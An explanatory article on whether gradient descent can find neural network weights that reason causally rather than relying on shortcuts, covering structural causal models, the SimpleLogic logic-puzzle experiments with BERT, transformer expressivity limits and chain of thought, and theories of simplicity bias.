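# Can gradient training find neural network parameters that reason causally, rather than shortcuts?

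## What would it mean for a neural network to reason causally?

Causal reasoning means working out what will happen if somebody changes something, or what would have happened had it been different. A neural network reasons causally to the extent that it reaches its answers by following causes to their effects, rather than by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the data. Networks learn their behaviour from examples, so the question is whether this training can produce such a procedure. This matters because developers train language models largely to predict text and then use them to choose actions, which can change the circumstances the text described. A network that has mistaken a correlate for a cause may therefore choose bad actions even if it predicts well.

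### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a coded piece of text, and outputs other numbers, such as a label or a probability for each possible next word. The output for a given input depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. The architecture is the fixed plan of layers and connections. A parameterisation is one setting of all the weights, which determines the function the network computes.

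Training searches for weights that give a low loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Minimising the average loss on a fixed dataset is called empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in this procedure refers to reasoning, and two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, however much they differ otherwise.

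The same network architecture can represent many different functions, some of them useless. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 86% on new ones. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the same architecture again. It again reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.8% on new ones, about the same as guessing. The second run had found a memorising solution, which stores each training example separately and doesn't generalise to new ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which function training has found.

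### Structural causal models and three kinds of query

Judging whether a causal answer is right takes a formal account of causes. The usual one is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. Each variable in it gets its value from an equation whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, write the equation for the i-th variable as

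v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i),

where pa_i are the direct causes (the "parents") and u_i is the noise. The equations, together with a probability distribution for the noise, make up the model. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects gives the causal graph.

For example, a model could have three yes-or-no variables. The sun shines with probability 0.5. People wear shorts with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.1 otherwise, and they buy ice cream with probability 0.8 in sun and 0.2 otherwise. Shorts do not appear in the equation for ice cream, or vice versa. The sun is a confounder, a common cause that makes shorts and ice cream correlate though neither causes the other.

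Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about such a model into three levels. An association query concerns what is likely given an observation. Somebody walks past in shorts; how likely is a purchase? Half of all people wear shorts (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and nine in ten of those who do are out in the sun (0.45 / 0.5). So

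P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

For somebody not in shorts, the same calculation gives 0.26. Shorts are a good predictor of ice cream.

An intervention query concerns what would follow from setting a variable. Suppose the ice cream seller hands out free shorts and everybody puts them on. The notation is do(X = x), which means setting X to x from outside and so cutting X off from its usual causes. In the model, one deletes the equation for shorts, puts the fixed value in its place and leaves the other equations alone. Wearing shorts now carries no information about the weather, and the sun keeps its original probability of 0.5:

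P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

That is the rate at which people buy ice cream anyway, so the giveaway sells nothing.

The same deletion works on probabilities. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, write the joint distribution as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, which in this case is P(sun) × P(shorts | sun) × P(ice cream | sun). An intervention on shorts removes the middle factor. For a single common cause Z of X and Y, Pearl gives the formula

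P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

The formula for plain association uses P(z | X) where this one uses P(z). It therefore gives sunny weather a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.74 and 0.5. Using the formula with P(z) requires knowing that Z is the common cause and having records of it.

A counterfactual query is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. For example, if a woman wore shorts and bought an ice cream, would she still have bought it had she worn long trousers? To answer this, we first infer what we can about the weather and the noise from what she did, a step called abduction. We then set the shorts variable to "no" and run the equations forward with the same weather and noise. Because the equation for ice cream doesn't include shorts, she still buys the ice cream with probability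 1, compared with 0.74 for the association query and 0.5 for the intervention query.

The noise matters more if the question is about the weather. Suppose the equation draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each person, who buys ice cream if the number is below 0.8 in sun or below 0.2 under cloud. Of those who bought in the sun, a quarter drew a number below 0.2, so the chance that one of them would also have bought under cloud is 0.25. For a person picked at random, the chance of buying under cloud is only 0.2. The counterfactual chance is higher because it takes into account the purchase in the sun, which is evidence that the person likes ice cream. Calculating it therefore requires the equations, or at least facts about them. In Pearl's levels, a model that yields counterfactuals also yields interventions and associations, but observations alone do not in general yield the effects of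 interventions, and experiments do not in general yield counterfactuals.

### Three abilities under one name

Researchers who test language models use "causal reasoning" for at least three abilities. One is computing an answer from a stated causal model, such as getting 0.5 from the weather probabilities. Astorga and colleagues distinguish this from knowing how a system works. For example, someone who knows the laws of motion still has to calculate where a ball would have landed after a harder push. The calculation gets harder as the number of variables grows, even when the question states every mechanism.

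Another ability is inferring the causal model from data or experiments, without being given the graph. In a benchmark called Corr2Cause, a language model has to work out causal structure from stated correlations. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) found much larger gains on this benchmark from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, than from earlier approaches. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a more practical problem. The output of a simulated production system has dropped, and a language model can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls to find the cause and recommend a fix. A hidden SCM determines the result of every experiment.

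The remaining ability is recalling causal facts from text. Many documents state that smoking causes cancer, and a model trained on them can repeat this without computing anything. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, conjectured that language models succeed at causal inference only where their training text already contained the causal facts. Later evidence partly supports this. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on causal relations and how often its training text mentions them. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced the meaningful variable names in causal questions with placeholders but kept the causal graph and the probabilities. This lowered the accuracy of models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights by 7.6 to 27 percentage points across three benchmarks, so some of what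 had looked like computation depended on familiar words.

Evidence about one of these abilities is not evidence about the others. A network could recite the whole of a medical textbook and fail at the sum for the free shorts, or do such sums perfectly and have no idea which graph fits a hospital's records. Even within one ability, success can be narrow. Chen and colleagues also ran a suite in which the model still had to gather its own data, but the question named the comparison to make. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the yes-or-no questions there correctly. On the failing production systems, where it had to decide for itself what to test, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases, against 43% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the twelve models. (Success meant a fix that recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement, along with a largely correct account of the causes.)

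Language models' good results on one benchmark can also fail to carry over to another when the questions state the causal model outright. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested leading language models that did well on CLadder, a widely used benchmark of such questions. On CounterBench, an independent benchmark of similar design with abstract variable names, all of them scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to chance.

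### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A network that has learned a shortcut can score well on one test and fail on a very similar one. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution, the mix of cases from which the training examples come, but fails when the distribution changes and the task stays the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the mix of cases on which the network is tested or used.

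In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fitted the training images: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same layout could not have distinguished these rules.

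Clothing is a shortcut of this sort for predicting ice cream sales. A network that relies on it outputs 0.74 for anybody in shorts, which is correct until the seller starts giving shorts away and the right figure becomes 0.5. A rule that uses the weather gives the same two figures, 0.8 and 0.2, before and after the giveaway. Richens and Everitt treat many distribution shifts as interventions like this one on the process that generates the data, though they note that some, such as a change in how cases are selected for the records, do not fit that description naturally.

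Tests of causal reasoning can also contain shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues found that many CLadder questions state the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether imposing the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, without using the graph. In the shorts example, comparing 0.74 with 0.26 in the same way gives the wrong answer, that handing out shorts sells ice cream. The method fails there because it ignores confounding, which the do-operator is meant to handle.

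### Three obstacles

Training can end in a shortcut for more than one reason, and the remedies differ. One possible reason is that no parameters exist with which the architecture would carry out the correct procedure. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps each time it runs, and a long chain of causes may need more steps than that. More data will not solve this problem, but a larger or different architecture might.

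Alternatively, the right parameterisation may exist, but the data do not single it out. Position and shape fitted the star and moon pictures equally well. Likewise, records of clothing and purchases alone fit a world in which wearing shorts causes people to buy ice cream, where do(shorts) gives 0.74, exactly as well as a world in which the sun causes both. The effect of shorts is then not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would determine it. Data of another kind would help, such as pictures with the shapes moved around or an actual giveaway of shorts.

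The last possibility is that a correct parameterisation exists and fits the data best, but gradient descent doesn't find it. Gradient descent follows local slopes from the initial weights, and it can end at a different function that fits almost as well. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) constructs by hand a set of weights with which BERT, an older language model, solves every problem in a simple class of logic puzzles. When BERT was trained on such puzzles in the ordinary way, it did almost perfectly on new puzzles from the same generator but much worse on puzzles that another generator drew from the same class, so training had not found weights that solve the whole class. The search also matters when several functions fit the data equally well, because something other than the data then determines which one training finds. The leading candidate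 is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simpler functions among those that fit.

Learning theory has a similar division. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) organises the classical part of the field around approximation (what a network can represent), optimisation (whether training reaches a useful solution) and generalisation (why performance carries beyond the training sample). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) splits a network's error into approximation, statistical and optimisation parts. Approximation corresponds closely to the existence obstacle, but the other two parts match their obstacles more loosely. Statistical error comes from a finite sample and normally shrinks as the sample grows, whereas a confounded dataset can stay ambiguous at any size. Optimisation error is the gap between the loss that training reached and the lowest loss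 possible on the same data, and it is zero for a network that has learned a perfect shortcut.

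## Do parameters that reason correctly exist, and does training find them?

For most tasks, nobody knows which weights would make a network reason correctly, so it is hard to tell why a trained network fails. SimpleLogic, a class of logic puzzles, is an exception because *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang et al.) gives hand-built weights that solve it.

### The puzzles

A SimpleLogic puzzle consists of facts about a person called Alice ("Alice is kind"), rules ("If kind and calm, then brave") and a query ("Is Alice brave?"). The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion. The adjectives are arbitrary labels and all puzzles follow the same sentence template, so knowledge of the world and skill with language don't help.

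A simple procedure called forward chaining solves all of these puzzles. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until there are no new conclusions. Suppose Alice is kind, and the rules are "If kind, then calm" and "If kind and calm, then brave". Forward chaining takes one round to conclude that she is calm and a second to conclude that she is brave, so this puzzle has a depth of two. For a query that does not follow, the depth measures how far an attempted proof gets before it fails. Puzzles in SimpleLogic have depths from zero to six.

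### A network built by hand

BERT is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with the largest weights on those that match it best. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately.

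The hand-built weights make BERT carry out forward chaining. The first layer parses the text and packs each rule into one vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds 63 numbers that identify the adjective and one number for its truth value. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the empty slots. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies.

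Each of the following layers performs one round of forward chaining. Its attention part matches every condition with the conclusions that have the same adjective and brings over their truth value. Attention produces averages, so the result is not exactly 0 or 1. It lies between 0.8 and 1 if some rule has already established the adjective, and between 0 and 0.2 if none has. The feed-forward part then takes the values a, b and c of a rule's three conditions and computes a new truth value for the conclusion:

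10 × [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)],

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. If all three conditions hold, they add up to at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If one of them fails, the sum is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the formula gives 0. The conclusion therefore becomes true only when every condition is true. The last layer outputs the truth value of the query.

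A network of n layers can solve any puzzle that takes up to n − 2 steps, since it needs one layer for parsing and one for output. The standard BERT has 12 layers, so it can solve puzzles of up to ten steps, four more than SimpleLogic requires. Zhang and colleagues programmed this network, and it answered 100% of the puzzles correctly using only a small share of its weights. Correct parameters therefore exist for this task, so a lack of them can't explain any failure of training.

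### What training found instead

More than 99.99% of all possible puzzles have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so drawing training puzzles uniformly would be of little use. Zhang and colleagues used two other generators. Rule-Priority draws facts and rules at random and then works out whether the query follows. Label-Priority first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then draws facts and rules that agree with this. Either generator can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic. The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each, kept some for testing, and trained BERT on the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new puzzles.

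| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Variant of Label-Priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

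BERT was almost always right on puzzles from the generator it was trained on. But when trained on Rule-Priority, it scored 57.3% on the deepest Label-Priority puzzles, where random guessing would score 50%. Training on both generators seemed to solve the problem, but accuracy at depth six fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly so that a query tended to have more alternative proofs.

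The right answer to a puzzle does not depend on which generator produced it, so a network that had learned forward chaining would not have failed in this way. The data were also enough to tell the correct procedure from the shortcut, unlike the records of shorts and ice cream. Every puzzle can occur in either dataset, and forward chaining would have scored 100% where the trained network scored 95.5%, so with enough puzzles it fits the data better than what BERT learned. The main obstacle is therefore the search for parameters that carry out forward chaining.

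*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) uses this result to argue that training for low average error is the wrong goal for reasoning. Such training guarantees good results only on average, and only for data close to the training distribution. A model can have a small average error and still use a procedure that is wrong for a whole class of puzzles that seldom came up in training.

### Shortcuts that come with the logic

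BERT had learned to use what Zhang and colleagues call statistical features, overall properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the Rule-Priority data, the answer is "true" for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. More facts also make "true" more likely, while longer rules make it less likely, since a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

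These correlations follow from the logic, not from a mistake in the generators' design, and they will appear in any collection of puzzles not deliberately built to cancel them. They are shortcuts because their strength varies between generators. A network can combine many of them, including some too complicated for a person to describe.

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data. For each number of rules up to 80, half of the puzzles had the answer "true", so counting rules no longer helped. The network trained on the original data scored only 88.3% on balanced puzzles of depth six, down from 95.5%. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles of that depth from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing this shortcut helped, but most of the failure remained.

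Removing several shortcuts at once soon requires generating many more puzzles than are kept. Among Rule-Priority puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". Balancing this group without shrinking the dataset means generating at least 5.5 times as many puzzles and discarding most of the "true" ones. Among those whose rules also have a certain average length, the share of "true" rises to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Among those that also have exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and the factor 55.6. (The "false" puzzles must go from 0.9% of the group to 50%, and 50 / 0.9 is about 55.6.) Zhang and colleagues concluded that sampling could not remove all such shortcuts.

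### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The hand-built BERT works because no SimpleLogic puzzle needs more than six steps. If there were no limit on the number of steps, there might again be no parameters that reason correctly on every puzzle. A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, so it can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

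Computer scientists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates, including majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reviews proofs that circuits within these limits can closely approximate any transformer of fixed depth that answers in a single pass. So no choice of weights lets such a transformer solve a problem outside TC⁰.

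Deduction with rules like SimpleLogic's is very probably such a problem when the reasoning depth is unlimited. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) explains that an ordinary computer solves it quickly, but that it is among the hardest problems to split into parallel parts. Most computer scientists believe that no fixed number of parallel stages is enough for problems of this kind, though nobody has proved it. Making each layer wider is a poor remedy, because a transformer of fixed depth would probably need a width that grows faster than any power of the input's length to get beyond TC⁰ (*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 2025).

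A network can sometimes follow a long chain of reasoning with fewer layers than the chain has links. Suppose every rule has only one condition, as in A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E. One layer can merge neighbouring rules into A → C and C → E, and the next can merge those into A → E. Each layer doubles the number of links a rule can span, so the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

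In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found an exact limit for a related task, deciding which points in a graph are connected by a path of links. Each layer of the simplified transformer they studied triples the length of path it can follow. With L layers, it can solve every graph in which the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L links (9 for two layers, 27 for three). They proved that, with non-negative weights, it cannot do so for longer paths. Merging works less well for rules with several conditions because, as Vompa and Tammet point out, the number of merged rules can then grow exponentially.

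### Written steps as extra computation

A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the first layer can use a result that took all the layers to compute. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the length of the text.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves, under a standard assumption about circuits, that a transformer of fixed depth can keep track of five objects through a long series of shuffles only if it writes intermediate results. It can write down the combined effect of the shuffles so far and update it with each new shuffle. More generally, a transformer that writes T steps can imitate any circuit with T gates.

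*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that written steps add little power if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but a lot if it grows in proportion to the length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, according to the summary of earlier work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as such a power, including SimpleLogic's kind of deduction at any depth. So with written steps, the right parameters exist for that deduction too.

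A transformer can also do more sequential computation by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces an answer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that such looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a transformer can do by writing out steps, using as many loops as written steps.

All of these theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* warns that they do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use written steps effectively. On SimpleLogic, BERT had the capacity for the whole task and still learned something else, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

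### Can other training methods find the procedure?

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) reproduced the original failure in *Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained BERT on Rule-Priority puzzles, and it scored 50.0% on Label-Priority puzzles of depth six. They then tried two ways of teaching intermediate steps to BART, a transformer of similar size that can generate text.

In one version, BART learned to write out a whole proof followed by the answer. Trained on Rule-Priority, it still scored only 63.4% on the deepest Label-Priority puzzles, and its overall accuracy on Label-Priority was lower than BERT's. In the other version, BART only had to name one rule that currently applied or indicate that the proof was finished. A conventional program then applied the rule, added the conclusion to the facts and gave BART the result as a new puzzle. Accuracy was above 99.8% for every combination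 of training and test generators. In most of the few errors, BART named a rule that did not exist, for example by writing "courageous" where the actual rule had "fearless".

This second system's task was much easier, because the program kept track of the proof and each decision required at most one step of reasoning. Its success shows that a network can learn one step of forward chaining reliably from data full of shortcuts, but not that training can find weights that perform the whole procedure.

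Vompa and Tammet tested that directly. They trained small transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority puzzles of up to six steps and had them answer without writing anything. A plain eight-layer network scored 87.9% on new puzzles from the same generator and 56.8% on Label-Priority, averaged over all depths. The researchers then made three changes:

- For each training puzzle they added a near-copy with the opposite answer and almost the same number of rules and facts. Editing puzzles in this way avoids the cost of generating huge numbers and discarding most of them. It reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02, although some subtler features remained.
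- They let each position in the puzzle take in information from later positions as well as earlier ones. BERT does this too, but most current language models do not.
- They trained the same weights to write out the steps of forward chaining as a separate task. The network could not see these steps when it answered directly.

With all three changes, the eight-layer network reached 85.7% on Label-Priority, 24-layer networks reached 99.3%, and 128-layer networks reached 100.0%. Training can therefore find weights that solve these puzzles even when they come from a generator that supplied none of the training data.

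On their own, the near-copies left accuracy on Label-Priority almost unchanged, at 58.2%, and lowered accuracy on Rule-Priority itself from 87.9% to 55.7%. With the easiest shortcuts gone, the network learned hardly anything, rather than learning forward chaining. Better data helped only when combined with changes that made the correct procedure easier for gradient descent to find.

Networks trained without repeating a layer also seem to need many more layers than the solution does. Zhang and colleagues proved that eight layers are enough for six steps, yet trained eight-layer networks that included feed-forward parts averaged only 89.1% on Label-Priority, even with all three changes. A network that applied one layer eight times averaged 95.9%. The hand-built weights also repeat the same layer after parsing, so this design may bring training closer to them.

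Even the improved networks had trouble with chains longer than those in training. On Label-Priority puzzles of 7 to 12 steps, the eight-layer network with all three changes scored 62.7% when it answered directly and 87.1% when it wrote out its steps. Written steps can also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which accuracy fell from 100% to 1% when familiar operations appeared in new combinations. Some answers were wrong even though every written step was right, because the model had copied the steps of the most similar training case.

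Ye and colleagues found another cause of shortcuts in the training data. They trained two-layer transformers to decide whether points were connected in random graphs with 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points. The longest path in such a graph has nine links, which is within the theoretical limit for two layers. The networks had learned to call two points connected if both had many links.

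This happened because some training graphs contained paths too long for the network. On those graphs, tracing links step by step gives the wrong answer and guessing from the number of links often gives the right one, so training on them favoured guessing. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs, the same architecture learned a procedure that also worked on the chains. Examples for which no correct parameters existed had therefore kept training from finding correct parameters for the others. This can't fully explain the results on SimpleLogic, where every puzzle is within BERT's theoretical capacity.

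Rewarding a model for correct final answers has given mixed results. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts and rewards those whose final answer a checker accepts. Vompa and Tammet applied a common form of RLVR to networks that already wrote out their steps and found no meaningful gain on new generators. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that such rewards can produce step-by-step reasoning on a simple chain-following task if the training data include enough easy examples.

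### Larger models

Large language models have mostly not been trained on puzzles from SimpleLogic's generators, so they have had less opportunity to learn the features of any one generator. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion weights. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles fell to about 50% from depth two onwards. Alibaba's Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both generators when it wrote out its steps, so its weights could support the right procedure, but not in a single pass.

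*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) tested several models on puzzles in the style of SimpleLogic, up to 11 steps deep. One set used English words as adjectives, and the other used random strings of characters. OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, got 100% on both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 got 93% with words but about 65% with random strings, so it still depended on familiar vocabulary. A BERT model trained on puzzles up to seven steps deep got 71% with words and 61% with random strings.

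GPT-5's perfect score on 7,200 puzzles is strong evidence that transformers don't always fall back on statistical features in such puzzles, because those features almost never determine the answer completely. It is unclear from this result which part of GPT-5's training made the difference. Roy and colleagues also estimated that GPT-5 needed about 90 hours of running time, compared with about ten minutes for BERT.

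### From deduction to causal reasoning

SimpleLogic tests deduction, not causal inference. The puzzles state all the rules, so solving them does not require discovering what causes what. They contain no confounders or noise, and "if kind, then calm" does not mean that making Alice kind would make her calm. Roy and colleagues call deduction the backbone of causal reasoning, which is reasonable if they mean computing an answer from a stated causal model, one of the abilities called causal reasoning.

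Logical deduction is closely connected to causal reasoning when the causal model is deterministic. Suppose the rules are "if sunny, then shorts" and "if sunny and open, then ice cream", where "open" means that the shop is open. To find the effects of the intervention do(shorts) on a cloudy day, we delete the rule that leads to shorts, add shorts as a fact and run forward chaining. Ice cream doesn't follow, so wearing shorts doesn't cause ice cream sales. The hand-built BERT could run the forward chaining if someone else made the edits. It couldn't handle probabilities, and it can't reason from effects back to their causes, as counterfactual queries often require.

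The gap between what a network can represent and what training finds is likely to matter for causal tasks too, since they also involve chains of steps and contain easy correlations. In SimpleLogic, the gap arose even though either generator could produce every possible puzzle. BERT's shortcuts caused errors on 4.5% of the deepest puzzles from the generator it was trained on, so forward chaining would have had at least a slightly lower training loss. Confounded causal data, like the records of shorts and ice cream, can make the search harder by removing even that small advantage.

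## Why does training favour simple solutions?

Researchers use simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simpler functions, to explain both why networks generalise to new data and why they learn shortcuts, two outcomes that seem to conflict. Whether the bias helps or hinders causal reasoning depends on what "simple" means and on whether the shortcut is simpler than the causal rule.

### Four measures of simplicity

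*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. Four of them matter here:

- Description length is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers use substitutes, such as how far a compression program can shrink a list of the function's outputs.
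- Linearity and low frequency concern how smoothly the output changes with the input. A linear rule separates two classes with one flat boundary, and a low-frequency function rises and falls slowly. For inputs made of separate symbols, a related measure is sensitivity, meaning how often a change to one symbol changes the output.
- The weight norm is the overall size of the network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Smaller counts as simpler.
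- Ease of early learning is how few examples or training steps a network needs to learn the function.

These measures can rank two functions in opposite orders. Suppose that 31 switches control a lamp. Under the parity rule, the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up. Under a weighted rule, each switch has an arbitrary weight, such as 0.37 or 1.92, and the lamp is on when the switches that are up have more than half of the total weight. Parity has the shorter description, because the weighted rule needs a list of 31 numbers. But the weighted rule is linear, and flipping a random switch changes the lamp at most about one time in seven, whereas under parity every flip changes it. Transformers also struggle to learn parity, according to work cited in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), so at least for them it counts as complex by ease of learning. Forward chaining on the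 logic puzzles is similar, since a few lines of code describe it, yet BERT learned something else.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that, in theory, choosing the smallest weights that fit the data amounts to a strong preference for functions with short programs. But gradient descent does not necessarily find the smallest weights, so training may not find the shortest program.

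### Simple functions take up more of parameter space

One explanation of the bias doesn't involve training at all. If we choose a network's weights at random, many different settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple functions have the most. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, give the result as

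p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where p(f) is the chance that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is its approximate description length, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f, with a above zero. If a is 1, every extra bit of description halves the upper limit on p(f), and ten extra bits lower it about a thousandfold.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) tests this on untrained networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. Across 100 million random settings of the weights, individual simple functions came up many times. If all 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions of seven such inputs were equally likely, the same function would almost certainly never have come up twice. The strength of the bias towards simple functions depended on how widely the random weights were spread. With a large spread, the bias was too weak to make up for the much greater number of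 complex functions, so a typical random network computed a complex one.

On the parameter-space account, training works roughly like a random search among the parameter settings that fit the data, and it usually ends at a simple function because most of those settings compute simple functions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes the main evidence from Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated how often random weights that fit the training data perfectly would compute each function. Their estimates correlated well with how often gradient training found each function.

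Scimeca and colleagues applied the idea to shortcuts. They made pictures of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. For example, every object in one class might be a small red square and every object in another a large blue ellipse. They trained three kinds of network on these pictures, ten times each, then tested them on pictures in which the cues disagreed. All three relied mostly on colour. Two used only colour, so when another cue determined the right answer, they scored 33.3%, the same as guessing among three classes. When colour no longer predicted the label, they relied on size instead. On photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age were equally good predictors, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

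The researchers measured each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network that could learn to classify the training pictures by that cue. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000, which matches the order in which networks preferred them. The researchers also took networks that classified by one cue, shifted their weights at random, and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large shifts, and networks that used other cues gradually changed to colour. This suggests that colour-based solutions take up more of the parameter space.

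However, both measurements used gradient training. The results could have been the same if colour were easier for gradient descent to learn, however much of parameter space colour-based solutions occupy. The measurements therefore show that networks consistently learn some cues over others, but are weaker evidence about why.

### Gradient descent learns simple features first

The other main explanation is about the order in which training learns things. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that almost all of a network's early improvement comes from learning something close to a linear rule. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples for each step.)

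A network can learn more complex functions later, but once a simple feature predicts the label, the training signal for learning them is much weaker. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, each example affects the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. An untrained network has a p of about 0.5. Once a simple feature has raised p to 0.99, the example has only a fiftieth of its original effect.

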